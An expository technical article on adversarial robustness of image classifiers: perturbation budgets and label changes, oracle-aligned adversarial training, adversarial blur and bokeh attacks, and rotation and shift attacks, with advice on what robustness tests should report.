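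Robust models often change rank as the pixel budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet at a range of budgets. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. One pair of ImageNet models switched order only at budgets above the usual 4/255.

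To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues score each model by the area under its curve. They divide this by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model. A network trained by Gowal and colleagues scored highest on CIFAR-10 under L∞, although two others had beaten it by about a point at a budget of 8/255.

The area under the curve also has a drawback, because it fully counts budgets so large that some images no longer show their original class. A model gains area by wrongly keeping its old answer on those images. For the same reason, standard adversarial training's win over TRADES at 38/255 is hard to interpret. A better approach is to publish the curve and compare models over the budgets at which the labels still hold.

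### The smallest change that alters the class

That range differs from image to image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define its upper end as the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Here y is the true label of x, and O is the oracle, the label people would give. The symbol ⊥ stands for images that people cannot label, which do not count as a change of class.

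Suppose that the task is to say which half of an image is brighter, and that there are two test images:

| | Left half | Right half | True label | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 230 | 30 | Left | 101/255 |
| Image B | 140 | 116 | Left | 13/255 |

The smallest change that flips the label darkens the left half and brightens the right half by the same amount. In image B, 12 steps bring both halves to 128, which leaves no correct answer, and a 13th makes the right half brighter. Image A needs 101 steps.

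No single budget suits both images. A budget of 12/255 is safe, but it leaves out every change to image A of 13 to 99 steps, none of which changes the label. A budget of 50/255 covers many more of the changes that matter for A, but it also lets the attacker turn B into an image with 90 on the left and 166 on the right. The correct answer is then "right", yet the test marks that answer as an error, and adversarial training at this budget would teach the model to output "left".

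A model that has learned to output "left" here is also flawed, because the altered B is an invariance-based adversarial example, an image changed so that people see a different class while the model keeps its old answer. Tramèr and colleagues show that the problem is general. When a distance measure puts some image of another class closer to x than some image of the same class, a model trained to be robust up to ε*(x) or less may still misclassify the more distant image of the same class, and a model trained with a larger budget will misclassify the nearby image of the other class.

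A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If a distance measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a classifier could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known image.

Real images behave much like A and B. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared attacked images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. High-contrast images still showed their original class at budgets that had changed the apparent class of low-contrast ones. The effect also depends on the direction of the change. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), a CIFAR-10 ship altered by an L2 distance of 1.12 could pass for a car at first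 glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 is still clearly a horse.

### Invariance-based examples on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. To alter a digit, their program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. For the L0 norm, it also dropped changes that weren't needed to form the new digit. One author made another 50 examples by hand in an image editor.

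Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The last two columns of the table show how often each network agreed with people on images whose label had changed:

| Automated attack | Success with people | Undefended network | Network trained at L∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | 80% | 56% |
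| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The handmade images changed people's answers 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% of the time at 0.4, so the program missed many possible changes. The samples are small, with 100 automated images for each attack, but every robust model in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Networks trained with larger budgets did worse, and even training below 0.1 had some effect.

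One of the attacked models had a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer on a given image. It guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set for any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof, but it agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but some of the changes it covers alter which digit the image shows.

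Tramèr and colleagues attribute a model's ability to ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images to the tidiness of MNIST. Its digits are centred and straightened, so crude features such as the number of bright pixels can help to predict the digit, and a perturbation of 0.4 can leave those features intact. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but at large budgets they still did worse than the undefended network.

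Borji extended the idea with an attack that alters an image heavily but uses gradient descent to lower the loss for the true label, rather than raise it as attacks usually do. This raises the model's confidence in its original answer. With perturbations of L∞ size 0.9, the images looked like noise, but his MNIST network still gave more than 99% of them their original label. The model should have changed its answer or abstained on these images too, although they are not invariance-based examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because people see no digit in them.

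In 2020 it was unclear how far this applied to photographs, because no model for natural images was robust enough to show the effect. But Tramèr and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 defences designed to withstand changes of up to 32/255 were already insensitive to real changes of class.

### Adversarial training at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues tried to train for larger budgets without creating this fault. They regarded 32/255 on CIFAR-10 as too much, because many attacked images then show something else, and chose 16/255, where some images have partly changed and others look the same as before. Their ideal model would meet three conditions within that budget:

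- It keeps its answer when people would keep theirs.
- It switches to the new class when people would.
- It may give any answer when people cannot label the image.

Nobody can ask people about every image during training, so the researchers used clean accuracy, robust accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255, and robust accuracy at 16/255 under two gradient-free attacks, Square and Ray-S, as substitutes. Gradient-free attacks seldom add features of another class, so the original label is more likely to still be correct.

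Simply raising the budget of ordinary adversarial training works badly. PGD may turn a frog into something that looks partly like a deer, while the training label is still "frog". The network has to fit contradictory examples, and its clean accuracy drops. The table shows the results of three existing methods on CIFAR-10. AWP is TRADES with an extra step that trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters.

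| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |

PGD training gained robustness at 16/255 but lost 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES and AWP became worse on every measure, including robustness at 16/255, the goal of their training. In another change of rank, PGD training at 16/255 does worse than TRADES training at 8/255 in the 8/255 test but better in the 16/255 test.

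The alternative that Addepalli and colleagues proposed, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), builds on AWP and treats the two kinds of attacked image differently. With a final budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, attack the images at 4/255. After that, raise the budget steadily until it reaches 16/255 at the end.
2. Up to 12/255, train in the usual way, so that the network gives the attacked image nearly the same output as the clean one.
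3. Beyond 12/255, alternate between two kinds of training step.
4. In one, run PGD with a reference budget of at least 16/255, then shrink the perturbation to fit the current budget. Train the network's output on the shrunken version towards a mixture of its outputs on the clean image and on the full-size attacked image.
5. In the other, make the attack look for an error while keeping the image visually similar to the original. Train the network to give the result the same output as the clean image.

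The mixture in the fourth step lets the network's prediction shift slightly. Suppose the network gives the clean frog a 90% probability of being a frog, and the full-size attacked version 30%. If the clean output has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture, the target for the shrunken version is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Ordinary training would have pushed the probability close to 90%.

For the fifth step, the attack maximizes the classification loss minus a multiple of LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, computed from a neural network's internal activations. LPIPS did not distinguish changes that kept the label from changes that altered it when computed with the usual network, but it did with an adversarially trained one. Addepalli and colleagues therefore computed it with a running average of the weights of the network they were training.

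The fourth step is the weak point because it uses the network's own answer on the full-size attacked image in place of human judgement. This is reasonable if attacks on robust networks really do produce recognisable features of other classes, but a network that misclassifies the attacked image will be trained on the wrong label.

The results on CIFAR-10 were better than those of AWP, by modest margins:

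| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Square and Ray-S at 16/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |

The gains were larger on high-contrast images, where the original label is more likely to still apply, so the extra robustness seems to be mostly against changes that don't alter the correct label.

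Addepalli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 without the mixed targets or LPIPS. Its clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, while its accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%. This trade-off is expected, because the network's predictions now changed less readily when the image was altered. But even this version did far better than AWP trained at 16/255, so much of the improvement must have come from other parts of the training method, such as gradually increasing the budget.

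These figures date from 2022, and the best-documented progress since then has been at 8/255. The WideResNet's 58.04% beat the best RobustBench entry that used no extra training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues now lead the benchmark with 73.71%, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They estimate that robust accuracy should level off near 90% however much data and computation developers add, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

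Part of the reason may be that some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. From a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this is true of about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces against their best model at 8/255. The conflict that Addepalli and colleagues found at 16/255 therefore already affects the strongest CIFAR-10 model at the standard budget. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should produce only images that still fit the original label.

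## Testing with adversarial blur

Blur gives an attacker much less freedom than a large pixel budget, which lets the attacker draw parts of another object into an image. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so no pixel can end up brighter or darker than everything nearby. Heavy blur usually makes an object hard to recognise without making it look like something else.

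### Blur kernels

The weights form a small grid called a blur kernel. In symbols, the new value of pixel p is

x′(p) = Σ k(q − p) · x(q), summed over the pixels q around p

where k(q − p) is the weight for a pixel at that offset. The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, which keeps the overall brightness the same.

*Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) gives two common 3 × 3 kernels. The uniform kernel has nine weights of 1/9. The Gaussian kernel has a weight of 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 in the four positions beside it and 1/16 at the corners. The uniform kernel turns a single white pixel (255) on a black background into a square of nine pixels, each with a value of 28. The Gaussian kernel leaves 64 in the centre, 32 beside it and 16 at the corners.

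The shape of the kernel depends on what causes the blur:

| Blur | Weights | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Highest in the centre, falling smoothly on all sides | Smoothing by software |
| Defocus | Equal across a disk | An object too near or too far for the lens |
| Motion | Equal along a line | Steady movement while the shutter is open |
| Vibration | Along a line, highest at both ends | A camera or lens that shakes back and forth |

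Vibration blurs an image differently from steady movement because a shaking lens slows down at each end of its swing. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) models the swing as a sine wave, so the outermost 10% of the path receives about 29% of the light. As a result, edges tend to look doubled rather than smeared.

For defocus, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, give the radius of the disk as

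r = (A / 2) · (f / D) · |D − P| / (P − f)

Here A is the diameter of the lens opening, f the focal length, P the distance at which the camera is focused and D the distance of the object. With a 50 mm lens that has a 28 mm opening and is focused at 2 metres, a point 4 metres away spreads into a disk with a radius of 0.18 mm. If the sensor is 36 mm wide, that radius is 7.7 pixels in an image 1,536 pixels wide, but only 1.1 pixels after the image is shrunk to a width of 224. A kernel size in pixels is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

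### Why direction and length matter

Suppose that an image consists of vertical stripes, with pixel values of 0, 0, 1, 1 repeating from left to right (0 is black and 1 is white). The table shows what happens when motion blur averages different numbers of pixels with equal weights:

| Blur | Values across the stripes |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 pixels across | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 |
| 4 pixels across | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
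| 5 pixels across | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Any number along the stripes | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

A blur that averages four pixels across the stripes always covers two black and two white pixels, so it turns the image an even grey. The same kernel rotated by 90 degrees averages along the stripes and changes nothing. A tester who tries only vertical blur could conclude that a stripe detector is perfectly robust.

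A longer blur isn't always more damaging. A five-pixel blur brings the stripes back faintly, with dark and light swapped, so testing only the maximum length can miss the worst case. When the four-pixel blur fools the detector, the error should not count, because people can't see any stripes in the grey image.

The direction of blur also matters. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred the camera images given to a model that estimates distances from camera and radar data. With a kernel size of 80, vertical motion blur more than quadrupled the model's average error, while horizontal motion blur roughly doubled it.

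### How ABBA tunes the blur to the model

Common corruption tests use a blur kernel chosen in advance. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the motion-based adversarial blur attack (ABBA), which instead adjusts the blur to each image and model.

Their first version gives every pixel its own kernel and looks for the kernels that maximize the classifier's loss on the true label:

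max over all k_p of L(f(x′), y), where x′(p) = Σ k_p(q) · x(q)

The weights in each kernel must add up to 1, no more than a set number of them can be nonzero, and the pixel's own weight must be the largest.

This still leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, and its neighbours include a 0 and a 200. The attacker can change the pixel to 150 by averaging it with the brighter neighbour, or to 50 by averaging it with the darker one. By choosing differently at each pixel, the attacker can produce something close to pixel noise wherever the image has some contrast. Guo and colleagues' images from this version do look noisy.

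ABBA itself is more restricted. A separate network marks the most prominent object in the image, and the attack treats the object and the background as two layers that may move in different directions. All object pixels share one kernel, and all background pixels share another. If m_o and m_b are the movements of the two layers, the attack splits each into N small steps and averages the results:

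x′(p) = Σ k_p(i) · [object moved by i·m_o/N + background moved by i·m_b/N] at p, for i = 1 to N

The objective is the same, but the attack now maximizes the loss over the two kernels and the two movements. Guo and colleagues allowed up to 15 non-zero weights per kernel and a movement of up to 0.4 of the image size in each direction. The attack runs as follows:

1. Separate the object from the background.
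2. Set both movements to zero and put each pixel's whole weight on itself, so that the image starts unchanged.
3. Build the blurred image from the current kernels and movements.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the blurred image, and from it the gradients for the kernels and movements.
5. Change the kernels and movements by one step in the directions that raise the loss.
6. Repeat from the third step until the model makes an error or the attack has run ten times.

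### ABBA's results

Guo and colleagues tested ABBA on a set of ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition. They built all the attacked images using Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015, and then submitted the same images to other models. The table shows how often each attack caused an error:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
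| Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 22.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| Defocus blur | 30.0% | 16.8% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| ABBA | 65.6% | 31.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| Free kernels | 89.2% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Pixel noise (MI-FGSM) | 97.8% | 47.1% | 20.5% | 6.9% |
| Pixel noise (TI-DIM) | 98.5% | 75.2% | 46.9% | 38.3% |

HGD is a defence that removes noise from an image before classifying it. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM, and TI-DIM is a variant designed to produce images that also fool other models.

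Pixel noise did best against Inception-v3 but lost much of its effect on the defended models. ABBA did better than MI-FGSM on these models, but was about level with TI-DIM on one and behind it on the other. Only the free kernels clearly beat both kinds of noise on them, and they are the least natural form of blur in the comparison. The defences were also designed to resist pixel noise, so their weaker performance against blur is unsurprising.

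These comparisons depend on the budgets, because blur and pixel noise have no common scale. Even the blur methods are hard to compare with each other. Guo and colleagues set both the standard deviation of the Gaussian and the width of the defocus kernel to 15 pixels. But a disk 15 pixels wide has a standard deviation of only 3.75 pixels in each direction, so the Gaussian spreads light four times as far.

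Much of ABBA's success comes from its unequal kernel weights. When Guo and colleagues kept all the weights equal, as they would be for steady movement, and tuned only the movements, success on Inception-v3 fell from 65.3% to 36.4%, about the same as for ordinary Gaussian blur. To produce ABBA's unequal weights, a camera would have to change speed during the exposure in just the right way.

### Moving a camera

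Guo and colleagues also checked whether a moving camera could reproduce the attack. They used a virtual neighbourhood with 70 cars in AirSim, a simulator with realistic graphics. For each car, they chose a view that Inception-v3 classified correctly and used ABBA to calculate a camera movement. They then moved the simulated camera along that path and averaged the pictures it took. This version of ABBA used equal weights and the same movement for the object and the background.

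| Images | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed by ABBA | 97.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Taken by the moving camera | 85.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

The camera movement worked well on the model it was designed for and poorly on the others, so an attacker without access to the model, or a close copy of it, would gain little. Some of the 10–15% may not be due to the blur, since the researchers picked the views using Inception-v3 and the other networks may have misclassified some of the sharp images.

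Even the 85.3% is hard to interpret without a comparison with random camera movements of the same length. If most long movements cause Inception-v3 to misclassify images from these views, the attack adds little. Guo and colleagues also moved a phone along a calculated path while photographing a cup, and Inception-v3 misclassified the picture. This shows that the error can happen with a real camera, but not how often.

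### Whether ABBA's images keep their labels

The movement limit is very large: 0.4 of the image width, or about 120 pixels for Inception-v3, which takes images 299 pixels wide. One set of experiments used 51 steps, at most 15 of which could have any weight. The smear is about 35 pixels long if those 15 steps are next to each other, but it can cover the full 120 pixels as a series of faint copies if they are spread out. A reader therefore cannot work out how strong the blur is from the two published limits.

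ABBA's formula can also produce effects that real movement does not. If the object moves and the background stays still, the formula as written leaves a dark gap behind the object and adds the object and background layers together in front of it.

Guo and colleagues used BRISQUE to measure how natural the images look. This automatic score compares patterns of local brightness in an image with those typical of natural photographs, and a lower score means a more natural image. ABBA's scores stayed low as its success rate rose, while the other attacks' scores generally got worse.

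But BRISQUE takes no account of what an image shows. If an attack replaced a photograph of a dog with a sharp photograph of a cat, the score would be excellent, so a tester can't use it to check whether a blurred dog is still recognisable. Guo and colleagues chose their limits after looking at attacks on many images, but they report no study in which people labelled the results, so some of the 65.6% may be images that people could not classify either.

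### Adversarial bokeh

Bokeh is the soft blur behind the subject of a photograph taken with a wide lens opening. Because photographers create it on purpose, an attacker could use it without arousing suspicion. Huang and colleagues trained a network to add bokeh to a sharp image using a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. Their attack uses PGD to alter the depth map, not the sharp image, so that the blur varies in ways that fool the classifier.

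On 1,000 ImageNet-like images, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 92.3% when everything was in focus and 86.4% with ordinary bokeh. Its accuracy fell to 4.6% on images designed to fool it. The same images had much less effect on other networks. VGG's accuracy, for instance, fell from 80.7% with ordinary bokeh to 69.5% on these images.

The result is surprising because the depth map hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, no depth value changed by more than 0.0003. If the map covered a range of 10 metres, a change of 0.0003 would be 3 millimetres. For the 50 mm lens described above, moving a point from 4 metres to 4.003 metres changes the radius of its disk by less than a hundredth of a pixel, even in the image 1,536 pixels wide.

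Such a small change in focus could hardly cut accuracy by more than 80 points. More likely, the attack exploits the network that draws the bokeh, which turns tiny changes in its input into patterns that fool the classifier. The attack may still threaten software that adds blur to photographs, but it is weak evidence about blur from real lenses. Huang and colleagues assessed the images with example pictures and automatic similarity measures, including LPIPS. As with ABBA, nobody seems to have asked people what the images show.

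### Blur attacks in 2025 and 2026

*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a blur attack to test a method for cleaning attacked images. The attacker starts with a uniform 5 × 5 kernel and may change each of its 25 weights by up to 0.025. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this reduced an undefended WideResNet's accuracy from 96.68% to 9.57%. The same attack had less effect on a network that recognises traffic signs, reducing its accuracy from 95.11% to 57.42%.

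It is unclear how much of this is due to tuning, because Nan and colleagues do not report accuracy under the uniform kernel alone, which already averages over nearly a sixth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. The limit on each weight also does not require the weights to add up to 1. If all 25 rose by the full 0.025, the image would become 62.5% brighter.

On ImageNet, the same attack is no longer restricted to blur. Nan and colleagues started from a uniform 15 × 15 kernel, whose weights are about 0.0044, and again allowed changes of up to 0.025. Many weights can therefore become negative, so the attack can sharpen edges instead of smoothing them. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.78% to 11.33%, but this drop is weak evidence about robustness to blur.

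Warnecke and Rieck show how effective negative weights can be. They trained a single 3 × 3 filter to fool a network on many images at once, and added its output to each image. Filters of this size caused errors on 30–80% of images, depending on the network. They report that ordinary blur caused fewer errors when it changed the pixel values by the same overall amount.

The networks in these two studies are all older types, such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Tests on newer systems have mostly used blur that was not tuned to the model. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed a webcam to a loudspeaker, pointed it at a screen showing 100 photographs, and ran YOLO11, a recent object detector, on the recordings. Vibration at 20–30 Hz and 155–180 Hz blurred and distorted the picture, and the detection rate fell by nearly 10%.

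This effect is modest, but the measure may understate it. The researchers defined the detection rate as the share of detections in which the model was at least 50% confident, which leaves out objects that the model missed completely. The camera was attached to the loudspeaker, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would work from a distance.

Zhou and colleagues tested five driving models with seven kinds of blur. They call the blurs attacks, but they used the same preset strengths for every image, so the results show typical rather than worst-case performance. One object detector, CRN, had a mean average precision (a standard measure of detection quality, where 1 is perfect) of 0.473 on clean images. With Gaussian blur, this fell to 0.442 at a kernel size of 15, 0.362 at 45 and 0.353 at 75.

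CRN's score probably levelled off because the front camera had become useless while the other five still worked normally, so the levelling-off is not evidence of resilience. The cars in this dataset have six cameras, and the researchers blurred only the front camera's images. The score also ended up at about 0.353 or 0.354 under strong median, horizontal, vertical and radial blur.

### What to report

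A blur test is hard to interpret or repeat unless the tester reports the following:

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Kernel shape, and whether the weights must be positive and add up to 1 | Negative weights allow sharpening, and a different total changes the brightness |
| Largest kernel and movement, in pixels and as a share of the image width | The same lens blur can have a radius of 7.7 pixels or 1.1, depending on the image size |
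| Lengths and directions tried | Blur along a stripe does nothing, and a longer blur can do less damage |
| Whether pixels share a kernel | Free kernels raised success on Inception-v3 from 65.6% to 89.2% |
| Number of search steps and their sizes | A short or badly adjusted search overestimates robustness |
| What the attacker knows, and any deblurring before classification | Camera movements designed for one model seldom fooled others |
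| Accuracy under untuned blur of the same strength | Without it, nobody can tell how much the attack added |
| How many blurred images people still label correctly | Errors on unrecognisable images should not count |

Guo and colleagues' paper gives step sizes of 0.04 for the kernels and 1.5 for the movements, but a single step of 1.5 would far exceed the movement limit of 0.4. The two step sizes are probably swapped.

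If the classifier normally receives images from a deblurring program, the test should include that program. DeblurGANv2, a network that removes blur, cut ABBA's success rate on Inception-v3 from 65.3% to 31.4%. But Guo and colleagues had not adapted the attack to DeblurGANv2, so an attacker who knew about the deblurring might succeed more often.

Published benchmarks can help testers choose a maximum blur strength. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses defocus disks with radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels, and notes that edges disappear at the highest setting. A tester could start with a limit below 10 pixels and lower it if people have trouble naming the objects.

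Brute-force search works as well for simple blurs as it does for rotations and shifts. Motion blur with equal weights has only two settings, length and direction. Testing every length from 2 to 15 pixels at angles 10 degrees apart requires 14 × 18 = 252 versions of each image, since directions repeat after 180 degrees. The same 252 results give both a typical-case and a worst-case figure.

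## Testing with rotation, shifting and warping

Rotating and shifting a sharp image takes only three settings, which are the angle and the distance moved in each direction. Engstrom and colleagues tested how badly these two movements alone can damage a classifier. If (u, v) is the position of a pixel relative to the centre of the image, a rotation by θ followed by a shift of (δu, δv) moves it to

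u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating an image by 30 degrees and then shifting it 3 pixels to the right moves a pixel that was 10 places to the right of the centre to (11.66, 5), measured from the centre. This position lies between two pixels, so the software has to mix the values of neighbouring pixels to draw the new image.

The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly a tenth of its width in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. Black pixels filled any gaps at the edges.

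### Gradient steps, a full grid and random tries

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of finding the worst setting:

- **Gradient search:** start at a random setting and take 200 small steps in the direction that raises the loss.
- **Grid search:** try five shifts in each direction and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image.
- **Worst of k:** try k random settings and keep the one on which the model does worst.

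The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks under each search, with a single random movement for comparison.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random movement | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random movement. Ten random tries lowered it far more, and the grid search lowered it even more.

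PGD works against pixel noise because the attacker can adjust thousands of values, and the searches tend to end at similarly high losses wherever they start. With only three settings, the loss has many low peaks, and a search that climbs one gets stuck. Suppose a network recognises a dog at every angle except those between −19 and −17 degrees, and the loss also has a small peak at 8 degrees. A gradient search that starts at 5 degrees climbs to 8 and stops, where the network still recognises the dog. The grid includes −18 degrees, so it finds the error. On MNIST the loss also has large flat regions, where the gradient can't guide the search.

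Gradient search can fail badly. An ImageNet network trained on random rotations and shifts scored 65.96% on unaltered images and 66.05% under the gradient attack. An attack that is allowed to leave an image unchanged should never raise accuracy, but this one started from a random movement of the image and sometimes ended on an easier version of it. A tester can prevent this by always including the original image among the candidates.

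Trying random settings works well when many settings cause an error. If 20% of settings do, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding one, but if 1% do, the chance is just under 10%. Most of the images had few settings that caused an error, which is why the grid found so many more errors.

Even the grid can miss errors, because its shifts on ImageNet were 12 pixels apart. The 31.4% is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy. A complete search in one-pixel steps would require testing 49 × 49 × 31 = 74,431 versions of each image.

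A tester should also combine shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, shifts alone reduced accuracy to 66.2% and rotations alone to 24.7%, but together they reduced it to 2.8%.

### Networks trained against pixel noise

Adversarial training against L∞ changes did little to help. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 6.0% under the grid search, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network, and it was 12 points less accurate on unaltered images. On MNIST, it scored 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Shifts of up to 3 pixels reduced its accuracy to 34.1%, while the ordinary network scored 89.8%.

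Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations and shifts with pixel noise from PGD, and found that the losses of accuracy roughly added up. If pixel noise alone lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points, and rotation and shifting alone lower it by 30, both together should lower it by about 50. Someone who uploads an image file can easily do both, so testing them separately would overestimate an upload filter's robustness.

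### What fills the edges

Rotating an image pushes some of it out of the frame and leaves black corners, and either effect could make a network misclassify the image. To test whether the missing content caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on these images. Accuracy under the grid search was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about half the original 31.4%, so missing content cannot be the main cause.

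They also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. This made little difference to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it mattered for networks that had trained on rotated and shifted images:

| Edges during training | Grid accuracy, black edges | Grid accuracy, mirrored edges |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirrored | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Either, at random | 57.0% | 52.6% |

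Networks that trained with one kind of edge did much worse when tested with the other, so part of their apparent robustness to movement came from having trained on the same kind of edge. Testers who report robustness to rotation or shifting should state how they filled the gaps at the image's edges. They can check the result with little extra work by testing with a second kind of edge.

### Worst-of-10 training and voting

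The obvious defence is to train on randomly rotated and shifted images. This raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

Worst-of-10 training works better. For each training image, the developer tries ten random movements and trains the network on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with random tries in place of PGD, and it takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Searching a full grid of movements would find worse ones, but it could make training hundreds of times slower.

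Engstrom and colleagues combined this with voting. The classifier makes several copies of the image, rotates each by up to 15 degrees, shifts it by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the most common answer.

| Training | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8% | 7.9% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random movements | 58.9% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
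| Worst of 10 | 69.2% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Training on a wider range of movements than the attack allowed, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, raised the best CIFAR-10 result to 81.5%. The worst-of-10 network for ImageNet lost no clean accuracy without voting and about one point with voting.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If the attacker has already rotated an image by 30 degrees, some of the copies may end up at 45. On MNIST, voting lowered the ordinary network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, probably because the network could not classify digits at such angles. The votes are also random, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new chance each time.

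*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a newer alternative called FoCal, which uses large pretrained models to estimate which way up an image should be, then gives the classifier only the image in that orientation.

In one comparison on images rotated by multiples of 45 degrees, this method had an accuracy of 72.1%, training on rotated images had 72%, and the two together had 73.2%. These figures cover only preset angles, so they don't measure how accurate the method would be against an attacker who searches for an angle that causes an error.

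### Shifts on newer networks

The networks in these experiments date from 2017 or earlier. Newer networks handle small shifts better, but a search can still find errors.

Part of the problem is aliasing, which occurs when a network samples its input too coarsely. Suppose a layer receives the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and passes on every second one. The next layer gets 0, 0, 0, but if the image moves by one pixel, it gets 1, 1, 1, although the pattern is the same. Averaging neighbouring values before sampling gives 0.5 in both cases. Vision transformers, which have replaced older designs in many systems, have a similar weakness because they cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

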